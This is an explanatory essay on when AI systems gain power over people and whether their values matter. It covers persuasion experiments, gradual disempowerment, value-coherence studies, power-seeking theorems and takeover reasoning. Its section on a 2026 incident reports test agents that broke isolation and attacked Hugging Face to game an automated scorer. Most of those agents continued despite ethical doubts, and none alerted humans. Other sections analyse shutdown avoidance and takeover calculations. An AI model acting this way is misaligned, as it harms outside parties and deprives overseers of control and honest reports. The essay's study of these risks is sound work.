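*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed the stance by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

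The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted participants' agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm shifted it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. After practising against the AI system and seeing what it would have written in their place, 43 of the debaters tried again and still trailed by 4.1 points.

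The advantage vanished when the AI systems had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, with roughly 50 words per message and a minute and a half between messages. Without these limits, the systems replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The AI systems' advantage probably came from volume, which supports the reply that speed can turn a modest advantage in skill into a large one in results.

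In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues returned to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The experiments did not test whether someone who talks to the same system every day would keep shifting.

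Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, particularly if those people worked in teams with simple tools. Alexander disagreed, arguing that nothing in evolution would have pushed humans close to the limits of such skills. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools, including AI, rather than because of their biology. The experiments make their prediction look less certain but don't refute it. Giving away 21p of a small bonus is hardly against anyone's interests, and the debaters had to type each message during the conversation, with copy and paste disabled. A team with prepared answers or its own AI system might have done better.

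The researchers also supplied everything the AI systems needed to influence people except skill. They paid the listeners, provided the chat window and chose which side the systems would argue. Outside an experiment, a political campaign might do this, and it would then hold much of the power. AI companies would also hold some because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

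### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. This need gives people leverage, as in Flint's observation that the courts would stop if their staff stayed at home. AI systems could replace people in one role after another, because each replacement saves money or gives somebody an advantage over a competitor. Workers can put little pressure on a company by striking if it can run without them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content, as is the case for some governments funded by oil revenue. The companies can meanwhile spend their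 profits on lobbying for rules that speed up the process.

On this argument, slow diffusion offers little reassurance. It gives people time to respond, but also time to get used to each small loss, and no single replacement may seem worth opposing.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but have no experiment or measurement to show how far it would go. Its least certain step is from losing work to losing political influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. A defender of the argument can reply that the police officers, soldiers and civil servants in those countries are people too, and expect to grow old themselves. No country has had machines do most of those jobs, so nobody knows how much influence voting would give people there.

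It is also unclear which AI system would have the power in this future. Thousands of systems might together determine how people live while each did a narrow job, such as pricing insurance or allocating hospital beds. That would satisfy the Power step only if "such systems" can mean many systems taken together.

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems have two kinds of power over people. They make or shape decisions that people have delegated to them and can mostly still take back, and they can influence people who talk with them, though the effect of one conversation largely fades within months. Power that people could not take back, whether an AI system seized it or people slowly came to depend on AI, is still a forecast. If a company or a ministry tried to take an important job back from its AI systems and found that it no longer could, that would be much stronger evidence for the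 forecast than higher test scores, which would do little to confirm it.

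## When the values of a powerful system make a difference

Suppose some AI systems do gain lasting power over people. We can test the Difference step for one of them by imagining that its values change while its power stays the same, and asking whether people would be better or worse off.

Holding power fixed is important because a system's values and power often change together in practice. If a hospital replaces a harsh program for ranking patients with a gentler one and also lets nurses overrule it, patients may do better, but this could be entirely due to the nurses' ability to overrule it.

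The answer to the test could be no for several reasons. The system might have no settled values, so there would be nothing to change. It might have values but no choices in which to act on them. Other people or systems might undo whatever it chose. Or all the values it could plausibly have might lead to the same result. So a powerful system's values are consequential only if it meets four conditions:

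1. Stability: it has values that carry over from one choice to the next.
2. Discretion: it has a real choice about what to do.
3. Lasting effect: other forces do not cancel what it chooses.
4. Divergence: the values it might plausibly have lead to different outcomes for people.

All four are matters of degree. The word "plausibly" is needed because almost anything would be terrible if its values were bad enough. A dialysis machine that wanted to harm its patients would be dangerous, but nobody builds dialysis machines in a way that could give them that desire.

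Competition can reduce either an actor's discretion or the lasting effect of its choices. A village shop that would go bankrupt without cigarette sales has little discretion about selling them. A richer shop can afford to stop, but its decision has no lasting effect on smokers' health if they buy their cigarettes next door.

### Hard cases

A volcano can destroy a town, but it has no values. The values that affect the townspeople are those of the officials who decide when to evacuate. A nuclear weapon has no values either, and what it does to people depends on whoever can launch it. If AI systems were like nuclear weapons, it would make sense to worry about their owners' values and ignore the systems' own.

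Markets are harder to classify. A market tends to send goods to whoever will pay most, but no single participant chooses the result. If one grain trader refuses to profit from a famine, the price hardly moves because other traders sell the grain, but it would move a lot if all of them refused. This matters for AI because one model can run in thousands of places at once, and competition between two firms does much less to offset a model's choices if both use that model.

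A judge has power over defendants, but if the law fixes the sentence at ten years, a kind judge and a cruel one must both impose it. Because a rule removes discretion only over what it covers, the judge may still have to decide whether a witness is lying, and her sympathies can affect that.

The values of a powerful AI matter even if it only carries out orders. A reliable tendency to obey is itself a value in the minimal sense used here, and a very consequential one, because an equally powerful system that obeyed only when it agreed could treat people quite differently. Orders also leave gaps. A hospital manager who tells an AI to shorten the waiting list probably wants it to find more operating time, but it could also shorten the list by removing patients who are slow to answer letters. The manager could forbid that only if she thought of it first.

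An AI with near-total control would have about as much discretion as anything could, and nobody could cancel its choices. Only stability and divergence would remain in question. If it favoured one outcome on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, it would affect people enormously, but giving it better values on Monday would help them for only a day.

Incentives make values less important in most ordinary cases. As Grace notes, even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. She expects incentives to work less well on more capable creatures such as advanced AIs. They would hardly work at all on a system with near-total control, since nobody could reward or punish it.

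### The comparison with corporations

Grace challenges the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by restating it with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and finds that most of it still fits. Corporations are powerful and pursue goals that are not those of humanity. People benefit from making corporations goal-directed, but it is hard to give a corporation exactly the goals people want. One that aims only to maximise revenue may do well for a while and then blatantly harm society. Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

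Grace anticipates the replies that corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. She answers that the original argument would then have to mention these differences, so that it applied to AI and not to corporations.

That seems right, and a defender can accept it. The argument would then need the further premises that AI systems will be able to act without people, will become far more capable than any group of people, and will act together more consistently than a company's staff do. The differences could be large. A corporation's employees can refuse orders, leak memos or stop work at the end of the day, and hiring more of them brings in more private aims. A company that runs more copies of an AI model may have none of these problems. But a critic can dispute each of the added premises.

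*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, objects that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation, and the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, just as with AI systems.

Governments are also a better test of the Difference step, because they usually have more discretion than companies. Korea was one country until 1945, and the two governments that followed have left their citizens with very different lives. The rulers' aims very likely account for some of that difference, though the comparison doesn't hold power fixed, since the northern government also has far more power over its people.

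Corporations look less threatening partly because law and competition leave them little room to act on their values. A generous supermarket and a greedy one in the same street will charge similar prices for milk. If one company owned every supermarket, its generosity would matter much more. The comparison with corporations therefore suggests only that values matter less where law and competition are strong, and those constraints might weaken for AI systems.

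Robert Miles observes in his video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* that people who call corporations misaligned superintelligences tend to divide along political lines over what follows. Some conclude that society should control corporations much more tightly, or even destroy them. Someone who thinks society copes well with corporations could use the same comparison to argue that it will cope with AI.

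### An illustration in numbers

The numbers here are invented to show how the conditions combine. Score human welfare from 0 to 100, and suppose that an AI system settles a share *k* of what determines the score. Let *v* be the score that the system's values would produce if they settled everything, and *r* the score that everything else would produce. Then welfare is:

*W* = *kv* + (1 − *k*)*r*

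If the system's values change from the worst possible (*v* = 0) to the best possible (*v* = 100) while *k* and *r* stay the same, welfare rises by 100*k* points. The gain is 2 points if the system settles 2% of what matters (*k* = 0.02) and 90 points if it settles 90% (*k* = 0.9).

Now suppose competition cancels 80% of the system's choices, so that those matters turn out as they would have without the system. Only a fifth of its share still depends on its values, so the 90 points fall to 18.

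Divergence works the same way. If engineers could guarantee that *v* would be between 60 and 80, then at *k* = 0.9 and without competition, the gap between the best and worst plausible values would also be 18 points (0.9 × 20). With both the guarantee and the competition, it would be 3.6 points.

These two ways of reaching 18 points are not equally good for people. The guarantee rules out the worst values. Under competition, factors other than the system's values determine most outcomes, and if *r* is 10, people will be badly off however little those values matter. A small gap shows that the system's values make little difference, but it doesn't show that people are safe.

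The formula also assumes that welfare is the sum of its parts, which it often isn't. A system that made 2% of all decisions could lower welfare by far more than 2 points if one of those decisions was whether to launch nuclear missiles. So *k* has to measure influence over welfare, which a count of decisions could badly underestimate.

### Whether slightly wrong values are good enough

The illustration leaves open how much *v* would fall if the system's values were slightly wrong. Value fragility is the claim that *v* would fall a lot if the system pursued those values with extreme intensity and faced few obstacles.

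Power might make a system's values matter more, as it would for a transport planner who cares about journey times but has never thought about noise. With a small budget, she will repair a junction and everyone will be pleased. With unlimited money and no opposition, she might run a motorway through every park, because each road saves a few more minutes. Her values are the same in both cases, but cutting journey times conflicts with peace and quiet much more when she takes it to an extreme.

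The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile by imagining an AI whose values were missing one thing. In his example of boredom, which Grace recalls, an AI that cared about everything people care about except variety might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

Grace objects that this shows only that it is bad to leave out part of human values entirely. Human faces are "fragile" in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace thinks that people who write down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, whereas an AI that learned values from many examples would probably make much smaller mistakes. She adds that people's values also differ, so if an AI's values fell within the human range, letting it determine the future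 might be no worse than letting some other person do so.

The comparison with faces is encouraging about ordinary cases, but an AI with near-total control would be looking for outcomes far better than any in its examples. A program that searches for the image a face detector scores highest can end up with something that doesn't look like a face. An AI's mistakes might also be concentrated where people can't see them. Suppose a care home trains an AI on whether relatives approve of what they see on video. The AI's values could match theirs in almost every case and still lead it to fake the video, because that wins approval too. The faked video would horrify both of two relatives who disagree about whether residents should have wine with dinner. The typical difference between two people's values may therefore be a poor guide to how far an AI trained on approval could go wrong.

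Fragility is about what a system would do with control, and doesn't show that the system would try to take it. Carlsmith separates these questions. He thinks the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about as well to an AI with perfect long-term values, which could use the power to do good. So an AI's readiness to take over doesn't settle whether the result would be terrible. An AI with slightly wrong values could also ruin the future if people gave it control, without having to seize it.

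In an essay on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith accepts a version of fragility. He grants that if a system has long-term goals that are not exactly right and pursues them extremely hard, the resulting world will be roughly valueless by human standards. He also thinks current training methods probably can't get such goals exactly right, but he denies that anyone needs to build a system like that.

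Carlsmith would rather build AI that safely follows instructions. Its most important values would concern its own actions, such as refusing to deceive people or to resist being shut down, and it would not need to want the same distant future as its users. He argues that such values can contain more errors without leading to disaster. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI might have a peculiar idea of what counts as deception and still refuse to deceive people in every dangerous situation it actually faced.

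If Carlsmith is right, people can make fragility less of a problem by limiting what they ask an AI's values to do. But its values would still matter, because safety would depend heavily on its disposition to refuse. Carlsmith admits that a system with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples didn't forbid. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down chances to gain power if they have strange drives. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, though he spoke only for himself.

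### Whether language models have stable values

The arguments about fragility assume that an AI system has values. Researchers have tested this assumption on language models, the systems behind chatbots, with mixed results.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji in tweets. In five runs with the same settings, the models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions, although they were highly consistent on mathematics. This is weak evidence about values, because several emojis may suit a tweet equally well, and a person with firm principles might also choose a different one each time. The models were also well behind the best available by the time the paper appeared.

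*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values that models express in short and longer answers, and finds only a weak correlation. A model's answers to a short questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to the values it would express in an essay, and perhaps a worse guide to how it would run a benefits office.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of statements and found that the choices formed consistent preferences, more so in larger models. In a more demanding experiment, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether those preferences held up when one of the options became better or worse.

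The researchers took statements from the earlier study and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions: the original, three less desirable versions below it and three more desirable ones above. To invent an example, a ladder about free speech might start with a government that lets people criticise it at home and end with one that lets them do so on national television. After checks, 100 ladders remained. They paired every version with 30 unrelated statements and had each model choose 20 times per pair, reversing the order of the options half the time. If a model prefers being free to criticise the government at home to some other good thing, it should not prefer that thing to being free to do so on television.

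Models often failed this test. Ajayi and colleagues counted a model as coherent on a ladder and a comparison statement if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The lowest was 10.1%, for a model that had completed only the first stage of training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Confusion about which versions were better does not fully explain the failures, because models chose the better version about 97% of the time when they compared two from the same ladder directly.

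The pass rate is strict in that a single dip counts as a failure, even a fall from 50% to 48%. By less strict measures, models mostly moved in the right direction, and a version's place on its ladder helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. The pass rate is also lenient, because a model passes if its choices never change. Opus 4.6 had the best pass rate, but its choices changed little as the options improved, and it showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest figure for any configuration. It may have had firm preferences that small improvements couldn't overturn, or it may have paid little attention to the improvements.

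Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the middle-sized one was the most coherent, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the pass rate of the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2% and of the largest from 41.3% to 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps, but the pass rate of GLM-4.5, an open model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

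The topic also made a large difference. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on statements about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, the models' values are least stable on a subject that would matter a great deal for a system with political power.

None of these experiments shows what a model would do with a real decision to make. The variation in its answers also doesn't show that a model has no values. A model that refuses bribes nine times out of ten has a stable tendency, even though nobody can predict its next answer. Raising that rate to 99 out of 100 would prevent 90,000 corrupt decisions for every million bribes offered. When a system makes a great many decisions, stable averages may be enough to make its values matter. A system that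 made one irreversible decision would need to be far more dependable.

### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026, AI agents acted in ways that OpenAI, their developer, had not intended, which gives some evidence of how dispositions affect action outside a questionnaire. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what had happened.

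According to an early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a somewhat different motive. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get passing scores anyway. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, under the same title, lists less common reasons, including finding answers to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or login details.

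It may hardly matter to Hugging Face whether an intruder came for the answers or for the marking scheme. For the Difference step, both motives suggest that the agents were disposed to seek a passing score by unauthorised means. Their capabilities explain how they could break in, but not why they tried. An equally skilled agent that said its task was impossible and stopped would have harmed nobody.

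METR describes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But these were exceptions. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but the doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

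This is about as close as the evidence gets to the test with power held fixed. If all 700 agents had shared the disposition of the one that refused, with the same skills and access, the attack would not have happened. But one agent's refusal had no lasting effect because hundreds of others carried on without it. The outcome depended on how the models behaved across many copies, so a developer would need to change the model's general disposition to prevent such an attack.

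As a sceptic can point out, better isolation would also have stopped the attack, whatever the agents' values were. That doesn't make their values irrelevant, just as a burglar's intentions still matter when a lock would have prevented the burglary. But the incident can't show whether further work should go into the model's values or its isolation.

The evidence about the agents' motives is also limited. METR inferred the motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove their behaviour. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to analyse it, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. The agents were also taking a scored test, which in many cases they had no legitimate way to pass. They might behave much better in a job without a score, in which case their disposition would be narrower than the attack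 suggests.

The Decoder reports that, before its investigation, METR had called on AI companies to find out what motives lie behind serious incidents of this kind and how training and deployment produced them, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. For the Difference step, an especially useful test would be to give the same models impossible tasks in ordinary work, with no scorer to fool, and see how often they still went beyond what anyone had authorised.

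## Whether a powerful AI system would seek more power

An AI system's values can matter without being dangerous. It matters to passengers whether their pilot wants to land safely, and almost every pilot does. The Difference step gives people a reason to care what an AI system values, but not to expect its values to be bad. Concluding that powerful AI is dangerous needs a further argument, and many authors use instrumental convergence. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so even a system with a harmless-sounding goal will probably try to get more power at people's expense.

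If a powerful AI system would seek more power, that also supports the Power step, because the system wouldn't have to wait for people to give it power.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that people often run together. Applied to power, they are:

1. Goal Realization: power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
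2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization applies to one goal at a time, but an agent's actions depend on everything it cares about. Goal Pursuit also leaves open how far an agent would go. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and very few try to rule the world, partly because ruling it doesn't appeal to them.

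The usual informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned AI systems, and that misaligned systems would seek power on this scale. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have little reason to overthrow anyone. To overthrow humans, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering them, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowering them to get it.

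Researchers have seen training produce odd goals. One agent was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad thinks such examples rely on very simple systems, or on goals that somebody has to write as a formula. When he gave Russell's case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, it refused to consider the plan because of the needless harm.

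In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) had already answered a similar point, arguing that an AI may know what people want and still not do it, just as a con man can understand honesty and still deceive people. GPT-4o's reply shows that it could recognise a terrible plan, which removes one way things could go wrong, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do if it ran the laboratory.

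### Turner's measure of power

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy collects the most reward over time. They define the agent's power in a state as:

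Power(*s*, *γ*) = [(1 − *γ*) / *γ*] × E[*V*(*R*, *s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state. The reward function *R* assigns a reward to every state, so *R*(*s*) is the reward for the current one. The discount rate *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent cares about the future. A reward one step away counts for *γ* times its full value, a reward two steps away for *γ*² times, and so on. *V*(*R*, *s*, *γ*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for *R* would collect from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward just for being where it is. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

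An agent's power in state *s* is how well it could do on average if it received a goal at random after reaching that state.

Suppose a robot has to go through one of *n* doors, each leading to a state it can never leave. The rewards behind the doors are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best policy is to choose the door with the highest reward, *M*, and collect it for ever. That is worth *γM* + *γ*²*M* + … = *γM*/(1 − *γ*), and multiplying by the fraction at the front, (1 − *γ*)/*γ*, leaves *M*. So the robot's power is the average value of *M*. The probability that all *n* rewards are below *x* is *xⁿ*, so the average of *M* is the integral of 1 − *xⁿ* from 0 to 1, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). The robot's power is therefore 1/2 with one door, 3/4 with three and 9/10 with nine.

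Now suppose there are four doors, and one leads to shutdown. Each door is equally likely to hide the highest reward, so shutdown is best in a quarter of cases. If there were a hundred doors, shutdown would be best in only 1% of cases. Most of the robot's possible goals favour staying on, even though it has no fear of death.

The theorems don't require rewards to be uniform or independent. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the rewards for the four end states are 9, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 9 in only six. In environments with certain symmetries, the action that keeps more options open is best under at least as many shufflings as the action that keeps fewer. The result applies to many environments where shutdown is possible, provided the agent cares about the distant future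 as much as the present. In Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid the ghosts, though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

Even if a preference for more options is common, it may be weak. In the example with doors, going from one door to three raises the robot's power by 0.25, but going from nine to twelve raises it by only about 0.02. The gains may shrink more slowly if rewards are usually tiny but occasionally enormous, since an extra door might then lead to an enormous one. So how hard an agent would work for more power depends on how its rewards are distributed and how many options it already has.

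Turner and colleagues prove their theorems only for perfectly optimal policies in finite worlds. They conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the earlier results to many decision-making procedures, including imperfect ones, that people can point at different goals by changing a setting. Turner's thesis adds that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of these settings leads to power-seeking, much as shutdown is chosen less often when there are more doors. These results largely answer the objection that no real AI is perfectly optimal, but they don't show that keeping options open means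 disempowering people.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics. He objects to what people infer from it, on three grounds.

He calls one objection premise shifting. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, so their natural place in the argument from power-seeking is as a reply to people who say they could switch off a dangerous AI. But that reply assumes the AI is already pursuing something catastrophic, which the theorems were supposed to help establish. The theorems' use of the word "power" does not help, because in Turner's sense an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, and an agent that wants to save whales would seek that kind of power too.

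Threat durability is about whether the danger would survive an easy fix. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless that the agent does internally, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. In the door example, shutdown was one door of four, so it was best in only a quarter of cases. If nine doors instead lead to harmless end states and three lead elsewhere, a harmless one is best in three quarters of cases.

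A defender could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that counting forty sheep is much like counting fifty, and would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it abandons the original result's method, which counted states as if each had its own chance of being best.

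The answer about sheep seems right, but the defender can still reply that the world outside Dreamland contains many outcomes that differ in ways an agent might care about, while the states inside hardly differ. However, the defender would have to know something about an agent's goals to say which differences matter to it, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it didn't require this knowledge.

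Thorstad's remaining objection, motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on those it would have if they were shuffled among its options. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't have the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shufflings that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training might reliably prefer shutdown to harming people, however many harmful options it had.

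Carlsmith makes a similar point in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), with a comparison he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to think the car in the showroom won't start.

This objection is harder to answer than the other two. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. So a lot depends on how well training can select an AI's goals. Carlsmith considers this an open empirical question, and a theorem about shuffled rewards can't answer it.

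### What convergence predicts about unknown goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow investigates what rationality alone would lead an agent to do if training selected its goals so badly that they might as well be random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's own desires, or offer more options later, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

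The biases Gallow describes can conflict, because a bid for power may offer more choices later but also leaves a lot to chance. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case a reader had raised. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it might leave fewer others to interact with.

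Gallow also warns that it is easy to make convergence true by definition. If "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then power is useful whatever you want.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right in the thesis without making it empty. He describes an agent choosing between paths that lead to further choices and chance events. A path gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. In the clearest case, one path allows everything another does and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the path that allows more. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

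But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney shows that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict how such an agent will choose. To adapt his example, suppose a lottery will send a traveller to one of four cities, and she must first choose between two paths. On the first, she can rule out one city, which leaves each of the others with a one in three chance. On the second, she can raise one city's chance to a half, which leaves each of the others with one in six. If she would hate one city and enjoy the rest equally, she should take the first path, which lets her guarantee a good trip. If she would enjoy only one, she should take the second. Predicting her choice therefore requires knowing something about her tastes.

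Trade-offs matter much less if one path leads to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever her tastes, a traveller who can choose any city does at least as well as she would on any other path. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be of relatively little use for predicting the behaviour of agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power and usually run great risks when they seek more power.

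One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. He expects agents to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, which might be true of an AI and the people trying to correct it.

### How easily the AI could take over

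Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an AI would weigh up before trying to take over the world. It would have to be able to make long plans and carry them out. It would also have to care about outcomes far enough ahead for takeover to be useful, since a system with five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. Even then, its decision would depend on five things:

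- how satisfied it would be with its best option that doesn't involve takeover
- how much it would value the world it ended up controlling
- how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely the attempt is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it

A rough calculation shows when an AI would have reason to attempt a takeover. Let *B* be the value to the AI of its best peaceful option, *F* the value of a failed takeover, and *S* the value of a successful one, after subtracting for anything the AI objects to along the way. Let *p* be the chance of success. If success is better than failure, the AI should make the attempt only if *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *B*, which means that *p* must be greater than (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

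If *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and *B* is 90, the AI needs a better than 90% chance of success. If it dislikes lying enough to reduce *S* to 95, it needs about 95%. If it gets little from peaceful options, so that *B* is 20, and *S* is back at 100, it needs just over 20%. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects *B* to be very low because they think AI values will hardly overlap with human ones.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, relies heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure, and even a slight preference for being in charge is enough reason to try. If there are many ways to take over, an AI that objects to lying can find one that doesn't involve anything it recognises as a lie.

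In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The plan makes sense only if takeover is very easy. Carlsmith points out that it looks much worse if there is even a 1% chance that the attempt will get the paperclip destroyed. And if an AI could take over only by hacking data centres or deceiving people, fairly imprecise training against hacking and deception might be enough to stop it.

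The argument from power-seeking is therefore stronger when more power is within an AI's reach. With the same values, the AI with *B* at 90 would leave people alone if a takeover had a 50% chance of success but attempt one if the chance were 95%. This makes the good behaviour of weaker systems less reassuring about stronger ones. A company or government that delegates control of its factories, networks and weapons to AI systems may also make takeover easy for a system that would never have fought for that control.

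Another commenter on the essay thinks that even an easy takeover could be against an AI's interests. Wars are wasteful, the commenter argues, and an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and legally buy a huge number of them. If different values alone made violent takeover worthwhile, people would attempt it far more often than they do. A third commenter replies that AI systems could get what they want without violence, perhaps by spreading an ideology or by lobbying for the right to pollute on a ruinous scale.

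The possibility that an AI would pursue its goals lawfully weakens the argument from power-seeking, but it has little effect on the argument that an AI's power makes its values matter. A law-abiding AI that owned most of the economy would have enormous power over people, so its values would matter a great deal to them even if it had never considered a coup.

### Evidence from model behaviour

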